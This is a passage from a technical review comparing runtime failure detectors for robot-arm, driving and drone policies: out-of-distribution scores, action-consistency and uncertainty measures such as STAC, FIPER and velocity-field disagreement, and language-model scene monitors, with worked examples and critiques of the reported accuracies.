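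*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) computes an attention map for each image, which measures how strongly each pixel influences the driving network's steering angle, and raises an alarm when the maps become unusual. In more than 70 simulations with over 350 failures, it predicted up to 98% of the failures up to three seconds ahead, 30% more than SelfOracle. The advantage was largest when the researchers had deliberately damaged the driving network. In those cases the road looks normal and the fault is in the network, so a monitor that only compares images cannot detect it.

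Newer detectors for robot arms also tend to score features rather than raw pixels. These features come from either the image encoder that feeds the policy or the policy's last layers.

### Why watch for unfamiliar inputs at all

Engineers already have the data that an OOD detector needs. They usually train a robot arm's policy on human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, and the detector can learn from the same recordings. Failures are harder to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways in which one policy failed at one simple task, putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table. A classifier trained on slips might not recognise a tilt. The paper also describes an earlier project that needed about 2,000 robot trajectories to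 train a failure classifier for a limited set of tasks.

An OOD detector can also warn early, because it checks each image before the robot acts on it. If the scene is unfamiliar from the start, the robot can stop before its first movement.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs also doesn't require anyone to list the hazards in advance. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to reduce the risk from known weaknesses and from conditions nobody foresaw during training. Stocco and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every hazardous condition for a self-driving car. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about traditional safety engineering, which needs most of the safety knowledge before deployment.

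Perhaps the best argument for this view also comes from their review. Before a safety-critical robot goes into service, its developers write a safety case, a documented argument that the robot is acceptably safe in a defined operating domain. Outside that domain the argument no longer applies, whether or not the robot is about to fail. An OOD alarm can be useful even when the robot would have succeeded, because the operator learns that the tests behind the approval did not cover the situation. A hospital might well want its delivery robot to slow down in such a case. The case for OOD detectors is weaker when they are judged by how often unfamiliar inputs lead to failure.

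### Why features work better than pixels

Small details barely change the reconstruction error, because it is averaged over all pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a painted line that the autoencoder has never seen covers 1% of the image. Even if every pixel of the line is reconstructed as badly as possible, the line adds only 0.01 to the error. With the gamma fit above, an image with the average error of 0.038 would then reach 0.048, well below the threshold of 0.065. A change in lighting would alter almost every pixel and could easily push the error over the threshold, even if the policy handles the change without difficulty.

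Images are also very large. The driving networks in the SelfOracle study received images of 66 by 200 pixels in three channels, or 39,600 numbers. A table of how each number varies with every other would have about 1.6 billion entries, too many to estimate reliably from the roughly 125,000 training images. In Xu and colleagues' simulated nut task, the image features and the robot's position together total only 274 numbers.

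Features are also directly connected to the robot's actions. In a VLA, a simple final layer converts the last features into actions, so those features contain whatever the policy has extracted from the scene to produce the actions. They can differ from the training data even when the actions look smooth, which gives a monitor evidence that the actions alone would not.

One drawback is that if the policy's encoder discards something new, such as a person's hand beside the arm, the features may look familiar. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

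### Distances to the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new feature vector $f$ lies from the average of the training features, taking into account how those features normally vary. Let $\mu$ be their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The squared distance is

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

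Take two features with

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}10\\20\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature has a variance of 5, and the covariance of 4 means that they usually rise and fall together. Now compare two new inputs, A = (13, 23) and B = (13, 17). In A, both features are 3 above their means. In B, one is 3 above and the other 3 below. This gives

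$$D_A^2=\frac{5\cdot 9-8\cdot 9+5\cdot 9}{9}=2,\qquad D_B^2=\frac{5\cdot 9+8\cdot 9+5\cdot 9}{9}=18$$

A and B are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 4.2. Checking each feature separately would not distinguish them either, because every value is 1.3 standard deviations from its mean. B is unusual only because its two features differ from their means in opposite directions. If the training features follow a bell-shaped distribution and distance accounts for how they vary together, 37% of familiar inputs lie farther out than A, but only about 1 in 8,000 lie farther out than B.

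*VLA-FAIL* applies this distance to the last-layer features of a VLA. The policy has a separate feature vector for each future action in a chunk, so the detector keeps a mean and covariance for each position in the chunk and uses the largest distance as its score. Because flow matching starts from random numbers, the same observation can produce different features each time. The detector therefore always uses the same random numbers and extracts features at the start of the flow, so that any variation comes from the observation.

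One mean and one covariance matrix describe a single oval cloud, which can fit the data poorly. For example, a feature might always be near −10 when the gripper is open and near 10 when it is closed. Its mean is 0, so a value of 0 has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and counts as the most familiar, although no training example is near it.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. The detector stores the training features $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and averages the distance from the new vector to the $k$ closest ones:

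$$s(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(f)}\lVert f-f_i\rVert$$

Here $N_k(f)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. In the gripper example, a value of 0 now gets a score of about 10, while values near either cluster score close to zero. But the detector has to store and search the training data, so practical versions compress it. DeepRoad, an earlier tool for self-driving cars, described each image by three numbers and averaged the distances to the 100 nearest of 600 stored images. PCA-kmeans, which Xu and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps the directions in which the training features vary most, sorts the features into 64 clusters, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

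Compression can discard what makes an input unusual. This may partly explain why DeepRoad did much worse than SelfOracle in Stocco and Calzana's comparison, although they had to write their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not public.

### Scores that a network has to learn

Reconstruction error works whether the autoencoder reproduces an image or a feature vector. Two newer scores also rely on a network that performs a simple task well on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones.

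Random network distillation (RND) starts with a target network $g$ whose weights are random and never change. Engineers train a second network, the predictor $h$, to produce the same outputs as the target on the training data. The score is the remaining difference:

$$s(x)=\lVert g(x)-h(x)\rVert^2$$

The target network's outputs have no meaning, but they can serve as labels for any input without manual annotation. The predictor network is trained to match these outputs only on familiar inputs, so the difference between the two networks' outputs tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones.

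The method depends on the predictor generalising imperfectly. If both networks computed straight lines, two training points would be enough for the predictor to match the target everywhere, and every input would score zero. Xu and colleagues note that detectors of this type have outperformed ensembles in practice but can be sensitive to network design. FIPER uses RND for its observation score.

Flow-based scores come from normalizing flows, which are networks that learn a path between complicated data and simple random noise. For their score logpZO, Xu and colleagues take a training observation $O$ (image features plus the robot's position) and a random noise vector $Z$, and train a network $f_\theta$ on points along the straight line between them:

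$$O[s]=O+s(Z-O),\qquad f_\theta(O[s],s)\approx Z-O,\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The network thus learns which way to move from any point on the line to reach the noise. During operation, the detector starts at the new observation, takes one full step in the predicted direction, and measures how far from the origin it arrives:

$$\hat Z=O+f_\theta(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert\hat Z\rVert^2$$

Xu and colleagues reason that the flow should map a familiar observation to where random noise usually lies and an unfamiliar one farther out. They also tested lopO, which uses the same kind of flow to calculate how probable the observation itself is. Unlike logpZO, lopO requires a quantity that is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features.

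The single step has a simpler explanation than the one they give. At $s=0$ the network receives the observation and no information about the noise. If the noise is independent of the observation and averages zero, as is standard, the best possible prediction of $Z-O$ is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give

$$\hat Z = O-O=0$$

for every familiar observation. In this one-step form, the score measures how badly the network misses an answer that is known in advance. That makes logpZO a close relative of reconstruction error and RND, rather than a true estimate of probability. It can still be a good detector, but engineers should not read its values as likelihoods.

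### FAIL-Detect: nine scores on six tasks

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in their FAIL-Detect framework. Most of the scores measure how unfamiliar the observation is, some also use the planned actions, and two (STAC and a measure of smoothness) use only the actions. The team used no failed rollouts before the test. They set the thresholds from successful rollouts, mostly with a form of conformal prediction that varies the threshold over the task.

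The four simulated tasks were putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, hanging a tool on a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. A flow-matching policy had 1,000 test rollouts per task in familiar conditions and 2,000 in which the camera suddenly moved up 10 centimetres, as if bumped. A slower diffusion policy had 125 and 250, respectively. On real hardware, a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, with 20 to 50 test rollouts per setting. Unfamiliar conditions for this robot included a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and a green towel instead of the white and grey ones used in training.

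The table shows how often four of the scores were among the best. The 16 simulated cases are the flow-matching policy's eight settings, each graded by both balanced accuracy and a weighted accuracy that gives more weight to the rarer outcome, usually failure. The 12 hardware cases include both policies.

| Score | Top three, simulation (of 16) | Best, simulation | Top three, hardware (of 12) | Best, hardware |
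|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | not run | not run |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The paper gives two different counts of logpZO's wins in simulation, 9 and 10. RND had better balanced accuracy, while logpZO had better weighted accuracy. PCA-kmeans, the only method in the comparison that simply measures distance to the training data, did poorly in simulation but reasonably well on hardware, where it was often among the fastest to raise an alarm.

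STAC was too slow for the real robot because it generates 256 candidate action chunks at every step. This took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

These rankings are less solid than they look. The two accuracy measures come from the same rollouts, so the 16 cases are not independent, and counting wins ignores the margins. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged a moderate 76% or so in simulation and 74% on hardware. A detector at that level might miss a quarter of the failures and interrupt a quarter of the successes. An operator would also have to choose one score without knowing in advance which would work best.

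The timing of the alarms helps explain what the scores detect. In the nut task, logpZO rose sharply when the nut slipped from the gripper. In the hammer task it rose when the arms dropped the hammer, and in the towel task when a fold went wrong. The demonstrations contain few dropped hammers, so a failing robot soon produces unfamiliar images, which is how a detector trained without examples of failure can recognise one. But some of these alarms come after the mistake has happened, so the detector can warn before the robot acts mainly when the scene is unfamiliar from the start.

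### VLA-FAIL: familiar features and consistent actions

*VLA-FAIL* combines the last-layer Mahalanobis distance with an action detector. Like STAC, the action detector compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, but it uses only one chunk per step and divides the disagreement by the movement speed. The monitor raises an alarm when either detector exceeds its threshold, and it adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

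The researchers tested it with π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks (about 80 rollouts per policy and task) and on LIBERO-Plus. They graded the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of rollouts that failed.

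The action detector did best when the robot made fast, jerky movements. With π0.5 on a task with blocks, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance tended to do better when the policy kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a default movement unrelated to the scene. Such movements can be smooth and consistent, so the overlapping chunks agree. With X-VLA on a long task with a drawer, the distance scored 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the action detector, and detected failures earlier. The distance generally gave earlier alarms at similar accuracy, partly because the action score needs heavy smoothing before it is reliable.

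The combination was among the top three methods on nearly all tasks, which was not true of either detector alone. It did not always outperform the better of its two detectors, however. On the blocks task with π0.5 it scored 0.81, well below the action detector's 0.95, because it has the false alarms of both.

The same experiments suggest that the choice of features matters more than the choice of formula. On identical last-layer features, the average scores over the six tasks were close:

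| Policy | Mahalanobis | RND | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Preparing the Mahalanobis distance took 70 minutes, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. The scores depended heavily on the features. Taking RND's features from random noise and all stages of the flow, instead of from the fixed noise at the start, lowered its score with π0.5 from 0.73 to 0.49. Using one mean and covariance for all positions in the chunk lowered the Mahalanobis score with X-VLA on a kitchen task from 1.00 to 0.67. So logpZO's lead in FAIL-Detect may not carry over to other policies and features.

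A good anomaly score can still produce a poor alarm if the threshold is too high. With thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts, the Mahalanobis detector caught every X-VLA failure on the kitchen task but only 1% of π0.5's. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest peak score among the 20 rollouts, so one unusual success can raise it above almost every failure. The action detector still caught 89% of π0.5's failures on this task.

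The Mahalanobis detector also requires the policy's fine-tuning data, which a company that buys a finished VLA may not have. Both detectors can miss a policy that confidently stops halfway or carries out the wrong instruction, because its features can be familiar and its actions consistent throughout. *VLA-FAIL* suggests adding a vision-language model that can judge whether the robot is doing the right task.

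## The case for watching the policy's own uncertainty and consistency

A tablecloth that was never in the training data does no harm if the robot arm still reaches for the right cup, so some researchers look for signs of failure in the policy's proposed actions rather than its inputs. On a task it has learned well, a policy usually proposes a clear motion and continues it at the next step. When it has learned too little about a situation, its proposals often vary widely within a step or keep changing between steps.

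A monitor that watches the policy's own uncertainty and consistency can be built without failed rollouts. It can also avoid raising an alarm when a scene is unfamiliar but harmless. Because policies plan several actions ahead, it may be able to warn of a bad action before the robot carries it out.

### Why a spread of actions can be harmless

A monitor can sample many actions from the policy for the same image and measure their variance. Agia tested this on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. An alarm based on the variance caught only 26% of the failures.

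A policy's samples can have higher variance when it has several good options than when it has no clear plan. Suppose an arm has to pass an obstacle. Half of one policy's samples pass 10 cm to the left of the obstacle's centre and half pass 10 cm to the right, so their variance is 100 cm². Another policy has no clear plan, and its samples spread evenly over a strip 8 cm wide, right in front of the obstacle. Their variance is only about 5 cm², so by this measure the first policy is about 19 times as uncertain, even though both of its options are good.

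The left-or-right variation is aleatoric, and a monitor should respond only to epistemic uncertainty.

### STAC: comparing overlapping plans

Agia's monitor Sentinel, first published in 2024, combines STAC with the vision-language model that judges progress from the video. If the policy predicts $h$ actions and executes the first $k$ before it plans again, its old and new plans overlap for $h-k$ actions. At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of plans and compares it with the previous batch over these shared actions.

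Two plans can differ only because the random numbers changed, so STAC compares whole batches of plans. When Agia instead used the smallest distance between individual plans, the true negative rate on the box task fell from 94% to 77%.

One of the distances that Agia tested is the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form it is

$$D=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

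where $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, and the bars mean averages over all pairs. The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar plans and close to 0 for very different ones.

In the obstacle example, let $k$ be 1 for two plans on the same side and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the old batch and a share $q$ of the new batch go left, the formula reduces to

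$$D=2(p-q)^2$$

If half the plans in each batch go left, $D$ is zero, as it should be. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, $D$ is 2. But if the old batch is evenly split and the new one goes entirely left, $D$ is 0.5, even though the policy has only settled on one of two good options.

STAC reduces this problem by adding up the distances over the rollout:

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D_i$$

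Here $D_i$ is the distance between the batches from planning steps $i$ and $i+1$, and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. Settling on a side adds 0.5 to the total once, while each switch between sides adds 2. Slight but constant jitter also accumulates. Agia sets the threshold from the final totals of successful rollouts.

On the box task, STAC caught 99% of the failures. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, STAC was the only tested method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

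A drawback of the running total is that it also grows with time. Suppose successful rollouts take 20 planning steps and add 1 per step, so the threshold is about 20. A stuck robot whose plans are just as consistent crosses the threshold at step 21, which correctly raises an alarm, but a timer would have detected the failure equally well.

Experiments in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggest that this matters in practice. Running totals worked much better on tasks where failures last much longer than successes. In the same paper, STAC had a balanced accuracy of 71% on data from Agia's PushT experiments, summing only over recent steps. That figure is also an average over ten threshold settings, so the running total may not explain the whole difference.

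### Sentinel's check for steady failures

A robot's plans can stay consistent even when it stalls or smoothly puts an object in the wrong place. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Sentinel uses a vision-language model for such cases. Besides the video and the task description, the model receives the time elapsed and the time limit, because a slow robot can look like a stuck one. GPT-4o raised a false alarm on every successful rollout of the box task when given only a single image, but correctly passed 91% of them when given video.

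GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this acceptable because a robot that is making no progress rarely needs an emergency stop, and STAC covers erratic motion, which does need one. Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does. Combining them increased the detection rate on the steady failures from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Agia acknowledges that combining alarms this way could produce more false alarms in other settings, and that some failures may be neither erratic nor steady. Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

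### FIPER: entropy together with an unfamiliar scene

FIPER replaces variance with entropy, which measures how many different places the samples fall into, regardless of how far apart those places are. For each future step in the chunk, it divides the space around the robot's hand into small cells and counts the samples in each. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$, the entropy in bits is

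$$E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

The action-chunk entropy is the sum of $E$ over all steps in the chunk. FIPER treats each step separately because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples.

In the obstacle example with cells 1 cm wide, half of the samples fall into one cell on the left and half into one on the right, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The policy with no clear plan fills eight cells evenly, which gives 3 bits. Entropy, unlike variance, therefore ranks the policy with no clear plan as the more uncertain of the two.

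The entropy depends on the cell size, which FIPER sets as a fraction of the range of motion in successful rollouts. If the cells are so small that every sample falls into a different one, the entropy is at its maximum no matter what the policy does. FIPER uses only the position of the hand, so the entropy may stay low if a policy is unsure only about when to close the gripper.

Entropy can also be high when the policy has several good options. Six equally good motions would give 2.6 bits, almost as much as the policy with no plan. This is one reason FIPER raises an alarm only when the observation score is high too, with both scores summed over recent steps. A choice between good options in a familiar kitchen raises only the entropy, while a new tablecloth may raise only the observation score.

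*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tests this on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Balanced accuracy averaged 78% for FIPER, 74% for entropy alone, 67% for the observation score alone and 68% for STAC. The gap between entropy and STAC was largest when sorting blocks into boxes, where entropy scored 65% and STAC scored 48%, no better than chance. Sorting offers many equally good choices, and STAC's distance tends to rise whenever the policy settles on one.

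FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. These results used a threshold that varies over the task and has no guarantee on false alarms. With the two conformal thresholds, which do have a guarantee, false alarms fell to 16% and 13%, but FIPER detected only 72% and 59% of failures.

The averages for all methods are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same five tasks.

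### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Römer, who also co-led the work on FIPER, and colleagues try to isolate epistemic uncertainty directly by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy more than once on the same data, shuffled differently each time. The copies should learn the same distribution of actions where the data determine what to do, even if that distribution contains several good options, but they are more likely to differ where the data are thin.

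In theory, the epistemic part is the entropy of all copies pooled together minus the average entropy of the individual copies. With $M$ copies whose action distributions are $p_1,\dots,p_M$, this is

$$I=H\Big[\frac1M\sum_i p_i\Big]-\frac1M\sum_i H[p_i]$$

where $H$ stands for entropy. The obstacle gives three simple cases with two copies:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Pooled entropy | Average entropy of each copy | Epistemic part |
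|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, equally often | Left or right, equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always left | Always right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always into the obstacle | Always into the obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both copies of the policy have learned to go either left or right around the obstacle, comparing them gives a result of zero, so harmless variety no longer counts. If one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, each is completely certain, and the problem shows up only when they are compared. The comparison does not detect the error if both copies steer into the obstacle.

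Computing these entropies for a real policy is impractical, so Römer and colleagues use the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of copies, which is never smaller than $I$. They then prove a formula that lets them estimate this divergence for flow-matching policies.

At each stage $s$ of flow matching, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which the unfinished chunk should change. For two such models with exact velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$, Römer and colleagues show that

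$$D_{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2\,ds$$

where $x_s$ is an unfinished chunk on its way through the first model. A simple case confirms the formula. For two bell curves with variance 1 and centres a distance $d$ apart, the integral gives $d^2/2$, which is the textbook value.

The practical score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), replaces the integral with a sum over a few stages. To monitor a robot with two copies, it is

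$$u(o)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_k\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\,\Delta s_k\,\big\lVert v^1_{s_k}(x^{(b)}_{s_k},o)-v^2_{s_k}(x^{(b)}_{s_k},o)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, including the instruction, and $B$ is the number of sampled chunks. $v^1$ is the velocity from the policy that controls the robot, $v^2$ is the velocity from the other copy, and $\Delta s_k$ is the spacing between stages. The monitor gives both copies the same observation and the same unfinished chunk, then adds up the squared differences between the changes they would make to the chunk.

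The factor $s/(1-s)$ gives more weight to later stages, rising from 0.25 at $s=0.2$ to 4 at $s=0.8$. This weighting fits the experiments, where disagreement at later stages was more informative.

The score is an inexact measure of epistemic uncertainty. With two copies, $I$ cannot exceed 1 bit, but the divergence between the copies has no upper limit. The trained networks also only approximate the velocities in the proof. This inexactness matters little for an alarm as long as failures are more common at higher scores, because the threshold comes from past scores.

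### How well disagreement predicts success

Römer and colleagues first tested whether VFD is higher on tasks where a policy performs poorly. They computed VFD from the first images of each of ten long household tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Long, then compared the tasks' ranking by VFD with their ranking by the policy's success rate. With the sign reversed, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that tasks with higher uncertainty always have lower success rates.

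The correlation was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for the world-action model FastWAM. For action-chunk entropy, the correlations for the same models were only 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29. FastWAM therefore tended to succeed more often when entropy was higher, which is plausible if much of the entropy came from harmless variation in its actions.

With only ten tasks, a single correlation of 0.44 or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. Römer and colleagues' figures are averages over many rounds of fine-tuning and three random seeds, so they are more reliable than a single correlation, but the rounds reuse the same tasks. The test also ranks tasks before the robot starts, so it cannot show whether the score rises when a particular attempt goes wrong.

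Another experiment supports the claim that the uncertainty is epistemic. If VFD measures a lack of data rather than harmless variety, new demonstrations should help most where it is high. Römer and colleagues used VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect for SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, and the policy needed half as many as with random selection to reach the same success rate. On a real robot with 150 new demonstrations, average task success was 47% with VFD and 39% with random selection.

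They then used VFD to detect failures during rollouts and compared it with their own implementations of STAC and action-chunk entropy. The real-robot test had 152 rollouts with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan, and 85 of them succeeded. The first three columns of numbers are balanced accuracies.

| Score | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot | Failures caught, real robot |
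|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 64% | 79% | 73% | 60% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 55% | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| STAC | 55% | 70% | 43% | 4% |

VFD also had a higher average than two OOD detectors, but its results varied considerably between tasks. On the real robot, it caught 86% of the failures when the task was to put a bowl on a plate and 30% when the task was to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it.

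VFD also missed most failures in Push-T, where the test conditions matched the training data. The policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of its attempts, and VFD caught 38% of the failures. One possible reason is that the copies of a poorly trained policy disagree even in successful rollouts, which raises the threshold.

STAC's 4% is hard to reconcile with the 80% it achieved on Agia's real chair task. The robots, policies and tasks differed, and the implementation may have too. Römer and colleagues drew 32 samples per step, compared only positions, and do not mention a running total.

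Each of these methods did best in its own developers' tests. Action-chunk entropy averaged 74% in the FIPER study but 54% on the real robot in the later study, which introduced VFD. An operator should therefore expect worse results than a method's developers report.

### What a second copy costs

VFD requires at least one additional model to run at every planning step. On a fast graphics card, SmolVLA alone takes 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Römer and colleagues measured how much time several versions of the monitor add and how accurate each is on the real robot:

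| Version | Stages compared | Chunks sampled | Added time | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 78% |
| Two copies | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 73% |
| Two copies | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 72% |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 70% |
| One copy plus a noisy version of itself | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 68% |

In these tests the robot executed 15 actions per plan at 15 actions per second, so it planned about once a second. Even the slowest version is fast enough for that, since the policy and the monitor together take 421 milliseconds, but it would be too slow for a robot that plans five times a second.

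The noisy version avoids training a second copy. Römer and colleagues add random noise to the policy's weights once and compare the result with the original. This saves almost no time while the robot is running, because the altered model still has to process the images and the instruction itself. Balanced accuracy fell below 46% with too much noise in the vision-language part. The researchers tried many noise levels, but an operator without failed rollouts could not compare the levels by balanced accuracy.

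### A policy that is confidently wrong

The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss failures where the policy steadily proposes a clear but wrong motion. In these cases, the policy's plans agree from one step to the next, and its samples fall into few cells. Sentinel's video monitor is meant to catch such failures, but it depends on a second model that can interpret the task, and it can respond only once the lack of progress is visible.

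FIPER has no such check, and requiring both scores to be high before raising an alarm makes the problem worse. If the entropy is low, FIPER raises no alarm, however unfamiliar the scene is. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raising an alarm when either score was high, with a constant conformal threshold, caught 93% of failures but also raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. That rule would still miss a confident mistake in a familiar scene.

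VFD can detect some confident mistakes, because two copies can each be confident and still disagree, but it cannot detect a mistake that both have learned. Shared mistakes are likely because the copies start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same demonstrations. Even Gupta and colleagues' taxiing networks, which started from different random weights, shared some mistakes. Adding more copies may help with mistakes that come from randomness in training, but not with those that come from the demonstrations.

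Some failures also have little to do with uncertainty about which action to take. Römer and colleagues note that a scene may look simple but still be difficult because of how objects behave on contact. For example, two copies of the policy might choose the same correct grip on a plate, and the plate might still slip.

Wrong instructions are a particular concern for VLAs because a robot can smoothly and competently do the wrong task. When Römer and colleagues reworded the instructions in LIBERO-Long more and more heavily, VFD rose as success fell. But they left altered instructions out of the failure-detection test on LIBERO-Plus because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those attempts, too few for a balanced test. It is therefore unclear how often VFD would catch a robot that is confidently doing the wrong task.

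## The case for a second model that judges the scene or the task

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call a scene a semantic anomaly when every object in it is familiar but the combination creates a hazard. For example, a Tesla once followed a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Other Teslas have braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

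The monitors in the previous sections would probably not work well here. An OOD detector has little to flag, because traffic lights and trucks are both common in driving data. The car's object detector can be confident and arguably correct, since there really are traffic lights ahead. But the system doesn't account for the fact that a traffic light on a truck doesn't control traffic. People can infer this without ever having seen it, and a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing may be able to infer it too. Some researchers therefore add a second model, separate from the one that controls the robot, to judge whether the scene or the robot's progress makes sense.

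### Asking a language model about a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the idea in the driving simulator CARLA with text-davinci-003, an early text-only language model from OpenAI. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT turned the camera image into a list of short phrases. OWL-ViT can search for any phrase, so the researchers gave it phrases that combined objects with places, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge".

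The list then went into a prompt with a worked example. For each object, the example answers four questions: whether the object is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The example classes a cyclist on the sidewalk as normal, but a pedestrian with a bright green balloon as an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light. The language model answered the same questions for the new list and then classified the whole scene.

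The test had 20 ordinary drives and 49 drives with a stop sign on a billboard, a traffic light on a truck, or something out of place such as an elephant. The anomalies made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, including the middle of an intersection. The language model flagged 92% of the anomalies, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 48%, and SCOD, which estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty, flagged 30%.

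The language model also raised an alarm on 22% of ordinary observations. At two observations per second, that is a false alarm every two or three seconds. The object detector had hallucinated many of the supposed hazards behind these alarms, sometimes describing a real stop sign as a picture on a nonexistent billboard. Given correct descriptions from the simulator instead, the language model flagged every anomaly and only 8% of ordinary observations, which is still a false alarm about every six seconds.

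The scoring rule also makes the 92% look better than it is. An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view, whereas every ordinary observation counted separately. Suppose an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, or ten observations. A monitor that raised alarms at random 22% of the time would flag it at least once with probability

$$1-0.78^{10}\approx 0.92$$

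The language model's alarms were probably not random, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate but caught only about half as many anomalies. The result with correct descriptions is also more convincing, since random alarms at an 8% rate would catch only 57% of anomalies.

Some of the mistakes were rather arbitrary. The language model flagged "a building by the road" because it might block the view. It dismissed one stop sign on a billboard on the grounds that the car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both answers.

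### A fast check followed by a slow one

A large language model can take several seconds to reason about a scene, which is too long for a drone in flight. AESOP, the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses one only when a faster check finds something unusual.

The fast check uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers first embed descriptions of scenes in which the robot worked well, giving vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$. During operation, the monitor embeds the current scene as $e_t$ and looks for the most similar stored one:

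$$s(e_t)=-\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, so a familiar scene scores close to −1 and an unfamiliar one scores higher. The experiments use the five most similar scenes instead of one. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that the stored scenes get when the monitor compares each with all the others.

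This is a nearest-neighbour OOD detector that works on descriptions rather than images. A description such as "a car on the road" is the same by day and by night, so a change of lighting doesn't have to trigger an alarm. "A traffic light on a truck" differs from every stored description, even though traffic lights and trucks are both common.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the slow stage begins. A larger language model receives the scene description and a list of fallbacks, and decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of them. Meanwhile, the planner makes sure the robot can still carry out the fallbacks. In one test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and GPT-3.5 correctly decided that the drone could land as planned. In another test, a second drone was already on the landing box, and the drone that was trying to land diverted.

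Using two stages leads to fewer unnecessary fallbacks than using one. Suppose the fast check flags 5% of harmless scenes and the slow model wrongly triggers a fallback in 10% of those. Only 0.5% of harmless scenes then end in a fallback, although the robot may slow down in the other flagged scenes. The drawback is that both stages must detect a real hazard. If each catches 90% of hazards and their errors are independent, the system catches 81%.

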